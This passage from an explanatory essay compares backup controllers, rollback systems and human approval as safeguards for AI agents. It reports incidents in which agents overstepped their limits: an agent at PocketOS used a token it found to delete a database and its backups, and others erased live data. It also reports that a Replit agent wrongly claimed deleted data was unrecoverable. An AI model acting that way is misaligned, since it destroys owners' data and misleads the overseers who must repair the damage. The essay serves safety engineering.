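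To decide whether a plan is permanently safe, the gate checks the distances between the robots along the way and then their directions at the end. If the straight lines ahead of any two robots don't cross, it counts them as permanently safe from collision. This isn't quite sufficient, because two robots moving in opposite directions along parallel lines one unit apart would pass the test and still come closer than 1.7 units. The problem is unlikely to arise here because the backup controller sends the robots outwards from the centre. But the flaw matters because the proof no longer depends on the backup controller and so depends entirely on the gate's check.

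The second case study uses a detailed flight model of F-16 aircraft, with 16 variables per aircraft. The advanced controller sends every aircraft straight across the circle, so they would collide in the middle. The backup consists of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks are a compressed, slightly inaccurate copy of the original controller, which was a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Analysis of ACAS Xu had mostly covered encounters between two aircraft. Before the flight begins, the gate holds a simple safe plan in which every aircraft flies in clockwise circles.

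| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach with the gate (limit 1,500 ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. With four, the aircraft stayed safe with or without the gate, but the networks alone pushed them much further apart than necessary. The gate let them fly almost straight and intervened only as they neared the limit. A safe design can therefore also interfere less, because it doesn't have to treat every possible conflict as a real one. With 15 aircraft, a pattern like a roundabout emerged that nobody had programmed.

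The same flight equations moved the aircraft and tested the plans, so these results apply only where the gate's model matches the world. Speed would also be a problem in practice. On a laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, probably too little for most plans. The system would stay safe because the gate falls back on its last plan when time runs out, but the aircraft might then just keep circling.

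### How Auto GCAS takes control and gives it back

The US Air Force already uses a backup policy of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s. In May 2016, when the system had been on the jets for under two years, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft rolled into a dive and dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

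In Auto GCAS, the advanced controller is a fighter pilot. The system doesn't need a mathematical model of the pilot, which nobody has. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path reaches the buffer, the system starts the recovery. The F-16 version always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could test this one manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognised it from their training.

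The system starts its recovery very late. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since the pilot would normally have pulled up by then.

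A backup policy also needs a rule for handing control back. Auto GCAS ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, and the pilot can interrupt it at any time. Hobbs and colleagues call a design "latched" if the backup stays in charge until a release condition is met, such as a fixed delay, a particular state or a person's decision. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the danger signal disappears. This gives the advanced controller more time in control, but the system can switch rapidly back and forth at the boundary, which wears out machinery and disturbs passengers.

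The condition for returning control should depend on why the backup took over. A pilot who has regained consciousness can fly again, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably propose the same thing a minute later. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which deals with an emergency and returns control quickly, from a reversionary controller, which finishes the job at lower performance after the advanced controller has behaved badly. The fixed rules in the booking example are a reversionary controller, and the service keeps using them until an engineer reinstates the agent.

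### Shields for agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the agent controls a physical robot, some errors can break the robot. One response is to subtract reward for dangerous behaviour, but the designer must guess how large the penalty should be, and there is still no guarantee that the trained agent will be safe. The other is to put a filter, or shield, between the agent and the robot.

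Model predictive shielding, which the computer scientist Osbert Bastani proposed in 2019, applies the Simplex idea to such an agent. The shield simulates the agent's proposed action for one step and then simulates the backup policy for *N* steps. Hobbs and colleagues give essentially the same test in their tutorial. If *x*₁ is the state after the agent's action, and φ(*i*; *x*₁) is the state after the backup has run for *i* more steps, the action may run if

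φ(*i*; *x*₁) is within the limits for *i* = 0, …, *N* − 1, and φ(*N*; *x*₁) is in *B*

where *B* is a set of states in which the backup policy can hold the system indefinitely. If the test fails, the backup policy acts.

Only one step of this forecast involves the agent, and the rest involve a backup policy that engineers chose for its predictability. Once the backup policy takes over, it also responds to new measurements, so it can correct small errors in the forecast. A fixed list of commands, like the plans in black-box Simplex, can't make these corrections, so when Mehmood and colleagues added sensor noise to their robot study, the range of positions each robot might reach grew with every step of the plan.

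A shield does not determine how the agent should learn from being overruled, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to include a shield in training as an active research question.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out to extend guarantees like these to frontier AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system operate only within agreed limits. People and AI models would together write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification, such as a cap on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Another AI model would search for a proof that the system meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the model that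 found it.

Black-box Simplex fits the idea well but had only a small place in this plan. Dalrymple listed three possible ways to produce an AI system that could pass such a proof: train it on cases in which the verifier had caught it failing, build the verifier into training as a shield, or deploy the system with a verifier fast enough to check every action. A footnote to the third option describes black-box Simplex, in which the verifier must certify before each action that a backup controller would still be "very likely" to bring the system back to safety. If the certificate fails or arrives too late, the backup takes over.

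The induction gives a guarantee that lasts forever only if every plan is certain to work. If each plan is only "very likely" to work, the small probabilities of failure add up. A system that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each certificate leaves a one-in-a-million chance that the backup would fail, those figures alone guarantee only that the probability of failure is at most 3.6% an hour. The true figure would probably be far lower, because the backup rarely has to act, but proving that requires knowing how often the agent will need the backup, so the guarantee would again depend on the agent's behaviour.

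ARIA changed course before anyone had tested the full plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the AI capabilities the programme had planned to fund would appear anyway, and that it would probably have selected none of the teams applying to build them. ARIA stopped the selection. By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a new thesis. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million set aside for adapting AI models had moved to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

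One reason concerns who should pay for AI capabilities and the other concerns politics, so neither is evidence against backup controllers. The new thesis still lists a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as one possible form for an application, for instance in energy or transport. The 2024 thesis expressed the hope that such a system could control a valuable piece of infrastructure. Testing that now depends on an application team choosing to build one before the programme ends in late 2027.

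### What could take over from a software agent

The examples so far have involved machines that move. For a software agent, the company first has to say what the backup policy needs to work. The fixed rules in the booking service need an intact table of reservations, a working connection to the payment provider and a good copy of the data somewhere the agent can't reach, so a state that lacks any one of these is not recoverable.

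Even this rough definition would be useful. To stop the deletion at PocketOS, a gate would have needed only the location of the backups, not a forecast of what car-rental customers would do on a Saturday morning without bookings.

The simplest backup policy is to do nothing, which works well between jobs but badly in the middle of one. If the booking agent has charged a customer's card but not yet reserved the room, stopping leaves the customer with a bill and no room. The gate can avoid this by treating the charge and the reservation as one action, to be completed or refused as a whole. But the gate can't stop conditions from changing while the agent does nothing. Most of the acetone plant's faults, for example, led to a shutdown when nobody intervened.

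A script can do more, such as finishing or cancelling half-made bookings, switching the database to read-only and putting up a notice for customers. Programmers can test it against every situation they have thought of, which makes it the closest equivalent to Sha's baseline controller, but it may handle other situations badly. For example, if the payment provider has failed, cancelling half-made bookings could make things worse because the cancellations may not reach the provider.

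An earlier version of the agent can handle a wider range of requests than a simpler policy, and the company has records of its performance, which are evidence of reliability but don't prove it. However, the old version may be unable to work with data the new one has stored. If the new agent has started storing each night of a stay as a separate row, the old one may treat a week's holiday as seven bookings. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on which backup is available, and an upgrade can make the previous version useless as a fallback without anyone noticing. The two versions may also share weaknesses. For example, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a customer's message could fool both.

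Of the backup options, a weaker model is the least like a baseline controller, because nobody can verify a small language model either. Black-box Simplex allows an unverified backup only because the gate can check the backup's plans. There is no general test for whether a sequence of emails and database commands is permanently safe, so handing over to a weaker model replaces one unverified agent with another.

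Handing over to a weaker model makes more sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts requests into categories, flags requests that seem to seek help with a cyberattack and sends them to a weaker model. If the weaker model doesn't know how to carry out the attack, the handover removes the danger, and an innocent customer whose request the classifier misread still gets an answer. The handover is less useful against ordinary mistakes. Suppose a classifier in the booking service flags 100 of the day's 10,000 actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones. A weaker model that takes over all 100 may well repeat some of the eight mistakes, and it may add new ones among the 92 harmless actions. The original agent still handles the two harmful actions that the classifier missed. For mistakes like these, the company would do better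 to send the 100 to a script or a person.

### When there is no safe default

Vehicles can stop, and engineers agree that a parked vehicle is usually safe. Much of the work companies want to give AI agents has no equivalent safe state. An agent halfway through removing an intruder from a computer network can't simply stop, because the intruder is still there. Yan and colleagues pointed out that an agent that handles invoices may do harm by leaving one unpaid. Critics conclude that the Simplex argument fails for open-ended work because its first assumption, that some policy can always recover, doesn't hold there.

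One reply is that many machines have no natural resting state either, and engineers have found substitutes. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but it can circle. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that inspects another one and, if something goes wrong, moves into a path that loops around its target without using fuel. Even these defaults may be temporary. The F-16s in the case study could circle forever only because they were simulated; real ones would run out of fuel. Mehmood and colleagues present circling as a way to give people time to intervene, and a backup policy for office work could have the same aim. It would only need to keep things from getting worse long enough to reach someone who can decide. For the intruder, that might mean disconnecting the affected machines, which is disruptive but tolerable for an hour.

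A company can also arrange the work so that a default exists. Suppose the agent is moving the booking service to a new payment provider. If it closes the old account first and the new connection fails, the service can't take money and no script can fix that. If it keeps the old account open until the new connection has worked for a week, the agent can go back at every step. The gate then blocks the closure until the week is over. Hobbs and colleagues call this property viability, which means that an action must not remove the last safe option for later. The project takes longer, and the company pays double fees for a week.

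Preparing several backup policies helps when no single one suits every situation. One system that prevents collisions between aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres. But backups can conflict, since an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and also about to enter forbidden airspace. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the more critical danger first, as a pilot would, even though the aircraft may then enter the forbidden airspace. A business would face similar choices, such as whether to keep taking bookings during a suspected data breach. People have to make these choices beforehand so that a backup policy can carry them out.

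Auto GCAS supports the critics more than its reputation suggests. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could be disastrous, or during landing, when the pilot is approaching the ground on purpose. It also stays off when the aircraft is too slow or a supporting system has failed. So even a single well-tested manoeuvre for one type of aircraft isn't always a safe default, and the pilot has no automatic protection in those periods. An office agent would need a much longer list of exceptions, and nobody knows how to tell when that list is complete.

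Some harms also can't be undone by any backup policy. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the list can't be made secret again. The Simplex rule still correctly requires refusing the email, but the gate has to detect that the attachment is a customer list and that the recipient shouldn't have it. A model of the backup policy doesn't help with this, so the gate needs rules about who may receive which information, or a person who reads the email.

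The proof also covers only the limits that somebody wrote down. An agent could refuse valid refunds all day while the database stayed intact and the backup rules remained available. So although Hobbs and colleagues regard a backup as a way to increase confidence in the system, they still expect engineers to have some confidence in the advanced controller. They also advise against the design where a simple controller could do the whole job, since the extra parts can fail or give an attacker another way in.

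## The case for acting first and undoing mistakes

Simulations and backup policies both require somebody to judge an action before its results exist. Supporters of undo would rather let the agent act, then reverse any mistakes. They argue that a real outcome is easier to judge than a forecast. An engineer can check whether a script merged the right customer accounts by opening a few of them, but to check the script beforehand, she has to work out what each line would do to data she hasn't seen. The real outcome also includes whatever a simulator leaves out, such as the partner travel site in the booking example.

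Undoing mistakes can also be cheaper than preventing them. A check in advance delays all 10,000 of the booking agent's daily actions to catch the ten harmful ones. Suppose that finding and reversing one mistake costs $50 in staff time and apologies. Ten mistakes then cost $500 a day, or five cents per action, and a check in advance would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile, even if it caught all ten. But if one of the ten can't be reversed and costs $100,000, the average rises to about $10 per action, so the case for acting first depends on which mistakes can be reversed.

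### Judging the result instead of the command

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument for language-model agents in *GoEX*. They propose "post-facto validation", in which a person judges the result of an action instead of the code that would carry it out. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Because some results will be bad, they add an undo feature, and "damage confinement" for actions that can't be undone.

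The software offers two kinds of undo for databases. In the first, the language model writes a reverse command to go with each command. Other users can keep working, but the reverse command may be wrong, so the software first tries both commands on a small mock database, which the model also writes. In the second, the database keeps the change provisional until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but other users may have to wait for the decision.

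For web services, the software keeps a table of reverse calls that have worked before. When a call is new, the model has to guess how to reverse it, and Patil and colleagues accept that it may be wrong once for each new call. Even one wrong guess is unacceptable if the call deletes a company's only database. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls it lists.

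Damage confinement mostly means withholding permissions. A user might let the agent read email but not send it, or give it the login for a messaging service but not for their bank. Patil and colleagues report no measurements of how often the reversals work, so *GoEX* is best read as a design and an argument.

### One booking change and four ways to undo it

A customer asks an agent to move a one-night stay from Friday to Saturday, which costs $30 more. The agent picks another customer with the same surname, edits that person's reservation, charges their card and emails a confirmation.

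A snapshot is a copy of the whole state at one moment. Like a database branch, it can take up little extra space because it shares unchanged data with the live version. Restoring the snapshot moves the reservation back to Friday, but it also erases every other booking made since. It doesn't affect the $30 or the email, which are on other companies' computers.

With a write-ahead log, the database records each change before making it. An entry might show that reservation 4471 is about to move from Friday to Saturday. If the machine crashes halfway through, the database reads the log when it restarts, completes the committed changes and reverses the rest. The entry contains the old value, so an engineer can also use it to move just this reservation back to Friday. The log can't reverse the charge, but it can show that the agent was about to request one. After a crash, the software can check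 with the payment provider whether the charge went through, to avoid charging the card twice.

A transaction groups several changes so that they take effect together or not at all. They become permanent at the commit, and until then nobody else sees the new date. A database transaction covers only the database, so the software has to queue the charge and the email and release them after the commit. If somebody notices the wrong name before the commit, cancelling leaves no trace. But nobody knows whether the bank will decline the charge while it is in the queue, so holding effects back gives up part of the advantage of judging real outcomes.

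Compensating actions still work after the effects have left the system. For example, the company can refund the $30 and email a correction. If there are several steps, the software should compensate for the most recent first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Database researchers have called this pattern a saga since 1987. It can still leave the company with a card fee and a puzzled customer.

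| Method | Reservation | Card charge | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Restored, but later bookings are lost | No effect | No effect |
| Write-ahead log | Restored on its own | Shows that a charge may have gone out | Shows that an email may have gone out |
| Transaction | Unchanged until commit | Held until commit | Held until commit |
| Compensating action | Edited back | Refunded | Corrected by a second email |

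### Sorting actions by how well they reverse

A company that wants its agent to act first needs to know which actions it can take back. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent (I): the action changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file. Programmers normally use the word more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated.
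- Reversible (R): another action undoes it exactly. Deleting a new file reverses creating it.
- Compensable (K): nothing undoes it exactly, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that has no backup.

They then define a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

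ρ(*T*) = (number of available tools in class I or R) / (number of available tools)

Suppose the booking agent has five tools, which look up reservations, look up prices, edit a reservation, charge a card and send an email. The first three are in class I or R, so the ratio is 0.6.

Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with an unavoidable cost if the user's wishes change. For a 12-step run of the booking task, that would be about five actions. However, the ratio is based on which tools are available and doesn't account for how often the agent uses each one. An agent that makes ten look-ups, edits one reservation and sends one email has taken only one action with an unavoidable cost. The ratio is therefore better suited to comparing sets of tools than to predicting costs.

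The class of an action can also depend on its circumstances. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, while Patil and colleagues say it isn't really reversible. Both can be right, since a follow-up email can correct a wrong date but can't take back a leaked customer list. A gate that sorts actions by tool alone would treat both emails the same.

Zhai and colleagues tested rollback for cases where users change their minds partway through a task. Their software finds the earliest K or X action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, reverses or compensates for what followed, and replans the rest. In one run, the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, and the software kept eight completed steps and compensated for one.

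Across 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this selective rollback scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, as judged by another language model. Starting from scratch scored 3.17, a statistically negligible difference, but discarded 11.41 completed actions per run instead of 0.78. Selective rollback used more tokens, about 137,000 per run against 117,000 for a fresh start, but it left fewer actions in the outside world to repeat or reverse.

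Continuing under the new instructions without undoing anything scored 2.78. Selective rollback beat that approach by about 0.3 points with DeepSeek-V3, 0.18 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. A weaker model may be unable to make much use of a clean starting point. The tools were simulated, so no real airline or hotel had to agree to a cancellation.

### Holding outside effects until the task is checked

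Cordon, a system for running agents, treats a whole task as one transaction. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cordon* that committing after each tool call is too early, because harm can come from a combination of calls, as in the medical-evacuation example. In their own example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note on the repair and prepares a Slack message that could reveal the key to the team.

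Cordon puts the agent's file changes in a shadow copy, which the agent can read and continue to edit, and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each step used, so it can trace a message back to a secret even if a summary has reworded the secret. Before committing, Cordon checks the files, the outbox and the agent's permissions together. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages, or discards both.

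Just before committing, Cordon writes a list of every change and message it is about to release, like a write-ahead log. If the machine crashes at that point, the software compares the list with the files and either finishes the commit or rolls it back. It won't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If the crash came partway through a command, a person has to work out how far the command got.

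Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows, each containing a forbidden effect. An unprotected agent produced the effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing approaches, such as checks on single calls, stopped 14 and detected another five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows covered five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the test gives little evidence of how it would handle risks its designers hadn't considered.

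The rollback test is more informative about undo itself. It used five failed agent runs, for 15 trials in total. Cordon's rollback took a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the work could resume in all 15 trials. Two of the usual undo commands in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of program files, left a median of 73 differences from the original state. The work couldn't resume in any of those trials because files that Git wasn't tracking stayed behind. With a clean-up command added, the work could resume in 12 of the 15 trials. The other three failed because Git hadn't restored changed file permissions, which shows that an undo command can finish without an error and still leave the wrong state.

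On the 45 workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when every approval was granted, an increase of 23%. When risky tasks were rejected, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many runs ended early. Every workflow was risky, so neither figure measures the overhead on ordinary work. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, the success rate with Cordon rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on one and stayed at 100% on the other, so the checks don't seem to interfere with ordinary tasks.

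### Saving a point to return to

Planarian, another system for running agents, lets changes reach an outside service and keeps what it needs to reverse them (Guo, Chen and colleagues, *PLANARIAN*, 2026). Each saved point, called a "statepoint", covers the agent's files, its running programs and the changes it has made on remote services. If only the files were restored, a report on the agent's machine could disagree with the remote database it describes.

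To save a statepoint, Planarian:

1. waits for current tool calls to finish and blocks new ones;
2. freezes the agent's programs;
3. saves the memory that has changed since the last save and takes a snapshot of the files;
4. notes its place in the list of remote calls;
5. lets the programs continue.

To roll back to a checkpoint, the system stops the programs, runs a compensating action for each remote call made since then, newest first, and then restores the files and memory. The agent keeps its record of what it tried and receives a notice that the environment has been rolled back. Without the notice, it might look for files that no longer exist or repeat the same mistake.

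So far, the remote part works only for databases that use the query language SQL. Planarian saves the old rows, makes the agent's change and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. It rejects any request for which it can't construct a reversal. The design also assumes that nobody else changes the same data, which would often be false in the booking service. If a customer adds a second guest after the agent has edited the reservation, putting the old row back would delete the guest.

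Guo and colleagues measured the overhead by replaying recorded agent runs and saving after each tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian added 1% to the completion time, whereas saving a full copy each time added 20%. On 16 software-building tasks, the figures were under 3% and 59%. On 50 database tasks, managing the local and remote state together added 3%. The overhead is small partly because much of the saving happens while the agent waits for its language model to reply. A faster model would leave less time for saving during that wait.

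Being able to go back can also make an agent better at its task. In a version of the game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier statepoints scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as one that couldn't. In two other games it scored 1.4 times as much. Some of the gain came from something other than going back, because an agent that saved statepoints but couldn't return to them also beat the plain agent. Games suit this method unusually well, since going back undoes everything that happened.

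### Undoing failed repairs

Repairing cloud services is a harder test because the system is already broken when the agent starts. *STRATUS* (2025) presents a team of agents for this job. It argues for letting them act without an engineer because failures in large clouds are too frequent for people to keep up with. Some of the agents detect a fault and find its cause, another attempts a repair, and an undo agent can reverse the attempt.

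The system's main safety rule, "transactional no-regression", is that a repair must not leave the service worse than before. After each attempt, the software checks whether the alerts have cleared, the system is healthy and users' workloads run. If a repair has made things worse, the undo agent reverses it and the team tries something else.

Suppose a service has four active alerts, and restarting the wrong component raises the number to six. Undoing the restart brings it back to four, so the next attempt deals only with the original fault. Without undo, a series of failed repairs could hide that fault among the agents' own changes. But the rule works only if undo returns the service to its earlier state, which the Git trials show isn't automatic.

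The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as successfully as earlier agents on the AIOpsLab and ITBench benchmarks. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from undo. The survey also finds that the evidence for rollback and related practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study from production.

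A broken service may also be getting worse by itself. If the alerts would have risen from four to ten without a repair, an attempt that held them at six did some good, but a system that compares the result with the starting state would undo it because six is more than four. Avoiding this mistake requires a forecast of what would happen with no action, like the one in the acetone plant, so judging by real outcomes doesn't always remove the need for a simulation.

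### Deleted databases and the backups behind them

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to a project of the investor Jason Lemkin. The agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried the platform's rollback anyway and it worked. A person therefore has to be able to start a restore without relying on the agent, and to know beforehand that the restore works.

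The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 is a harder case for supporters of undo, because the agent deleted the backups along with the data. In Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, Crane says the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also be used to delete storage volumes. Railway, the hosting provider, warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups.

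Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. According to Information Age, the newest copy it could recover was three months old. Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. Both accounts may be true if the old copy was the best PocketOS could reach by itself and Railway later recovered the rest. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether infrastructure-level recovery was possible. Even if all the data was eventually recovered, PocketOS had no reliable way to undo the deletion while its customers were waiting.

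Undo is therefore dependable only if no credential within the agent's reach can delete the backups. They could be kept in a separate account whose password isn't in a file the agent can read, or in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. The container that Patil and colleagues describe, which holds only the files a task needs, might also have kept the PocketOS agent from finding the token.

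A backup out of the agent's reach can still fail or be incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent reportedly erased a finished season and the backup also failed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and that the backups restored only part of the data.

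Restoring from a periodic backup normally loses some work. If the booking service makes a backup every night and the agent deletes the database at a random time of day, the restore loses half a day's work on average, or about 5,000 of the agent's actions. If a write-ahead log is stored elsewhere, the database can recover that work by replaying the logged changes on top of the backup. Staff should rehearse this on a spare machine, where they can time the restore, compare the number of reservations with the live system and check that the service starts. A rehearsal would also reveal leftovers like the ones in the Git trials.

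Somebody also has to notice the mistake before other work builds on it. Patil and colleagues list delayed feedback among the main difficulties with agents, which weakens their own case for judging results afterwards. If the booking agent assigns a room to the wrong guest, the mistake is easy to reverse after a minute but harder after a week, when the guest may have booked a flight.

Even a perfect restore leaves effects outside the system in place, and some actions, such as large payments, may need a person's approval first. For routine email, the booking service could hold each message for ten minutes while the agent continues other work. If the gate reverses the booking during that time, it deletes the message too. The delay wouldn't help with a mistake somebody discovers an hour later, and a customer standing at the hotel desk might want the confirmation sooner.

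## The case for human approval of high-stakes actions

The booking service can make up for most of its mistakes by restoring the table and offering an apology and a voucher, but those remedies wouldn't make up for a leaked medical record or a wrongful dismissal. Kaffes writes in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that hours or days may pass before anyone notices an agent's error. Supporters of human approval therefore want a person to approve or reject a small group of actions before the agent takes them.

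One argument for human approval is that a measurement can leave out important facts. The gate in the booking example checks the share of payments with a matching reservation against a threshold. That number can't show that one of the reservations being deleted is evidence in a lawsuit, but an engineer who knows about the lawsuit can stop the deletion.

They also argue that human approval preserves accountability. Someone who loses a job or a home because of a decision can reasonably expect an explanation from a person who made it and could have decided otherwise. X0PA, a recruitment software company, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The accountability argument would still apply if the software ranked candidates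 more accurately than the recruiters did.

### What makes an action high-stakes

An action is high-stakes if a mistake could cause serious harm that the company can't fully repair. The stakes depend on the size of the loss, whether anyone can undo it, how many people the action affects, and whether it changes anyone's legal position.

Irreversibility alone is too broad a test. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but the booking agent sends thousands of routine confirmations, and a second email is enough to correct a wrong date. An email that accepts a supplier's contract, however, binds the company. Partnership on AI likewise counts communications that could create legal liability as high-stakes, and scheduling and summarising as low-stakes.

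The number of people affected matters because small losses add up. If the agent overcharges 20,000 customers by $5 each, the total is $100,000, yet no single charge looks serious. The gate therefore has to add up the losses from related actions to determine whether they need human approval.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*. Without a reviewer, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the reviewer catches a share *r* of harmful actions, the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*), so the review saves *p* × *L* × *r*. With *c* as the cost of asking, the company should ask if

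*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Ten of the booking agent's 10,000 daily actions are harmful, so *p* is 0.001 for an action picked at random. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of harmful actions and each question costs $20 of her time. Asking then saves an average of $700 when the possible loss is $1 million but only $7 when it is $10,000, so it is worth the $20 only when the possible loss is above about $28,600. Asking about every action would cost $200,000 a day.

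*L* should be the loss that remains after any rollback. If deleting a database would cost $1 million but a tested backup reduces that to $5,000, the review saves only $3.50. A company that improves its backups can therefore request human approval less often.

The probability of harm also varies between actions. If a classifier flags 100 actions and eight are harmful, *p* is 0.08 for that group, and asking for approval is worthwhile when the potential loss exceeds about $360. This explains why IMDA also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The longer route isn't a great loss in itself, but it suggests that something has gone wrong.

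For rare disasters, *p* is hard to estimate. If the true chance of the $1 million loss is one in 100,000, asking saves only $7. A company that takes such an action a few times a year won't have enough records to tell whether the chance is one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. Supporters of human approval would rather list some actions that always need it, such as deleting the last backup, than rely on a guess.

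The rule also leaves out good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If she refuses a share *q* of harmless actions, and each refusal costs *g*, the company should ask only if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *g*

Suppose she refuses 5% of harmless actions. If a refusal costs $2,000, the right-hand side is about $120, and asking about the $1 million action still makes sense. If the refusal costs $20,000, because the hotel loses a large group booking, the right-hand side is about $1,020 and the company would do better not to ask.

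A reviewer can avoid some of these refusals by allowing for her own uncertainty. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) analysed a reviewer who blocks a learning agent's bad actions before they run. Her estimate of each action's value is wrong by at most β. If she blocks only actions that look more than 2β worse than the best one available, she never blocks the best action, and any action she allows is at most 4β worse than it. With β = $50, she would block an action only if it looked more than $100 worse than the best, and no action she allowed would actually be more than $200 worse.

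The proof limits the loss from one action, assuming that every later decision is the best one, so an agent that keeps making $200 mistakes can lose much more. Abel and colleagues also used programs instead of human reviewers in their experiments, because human review would have taken too much work.

Neither formula includes accountability. If a reviewer caught nothing, *r* would be zero and the rule would never require approval, but people who want a human to answer for a dismissal would still object to leaving the decision to software. However, a manager who approves everything without reading it provides little beyond someone to blame.

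### One action, a plan, a batch or two approvers

Approving actions one at a time allows the most precise review, because the reviewer judges a particular command on particular data. It also produces the most requests, and the reviewer can miss a harmful sequence of actions. In the medical-evacuation example, a reviewer who saw one request at a time might well have approved all four.

If she reviewed the whole plan, she would see all four together. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan, which may be more useful than only approving or rejecting it. But an agent can drift from its plan as it works. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that the further a human decision is from the result, the harder it is to say that the person authorised it. The gate can reduce this problem by storing the approved plan and requiring new approval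 whenever the agent departs from it.

Batch approval suits repetitive work. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. According to its case study in the Singapore framework, the head of human resources authorises each month's run in advance, specifying which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. One decision covers the whole payroll, but a ceiling on the total can't catch an error that pays one employee too much and another too little.

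Two approvers make sense for the largest losses. If each independently catches 70% of harmful actions, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so together they catch 91%. The second approver adds 21 percentage points, which is worth $20 a question when the possible loss exceeds about $95,000. The gain shrinks if the second approver can see that the first has approved, or if both rely on the same misleading summary. Wrong refusals also become more common, because either approver can refuse a good action.

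According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act bars organisations from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

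### What a request should show

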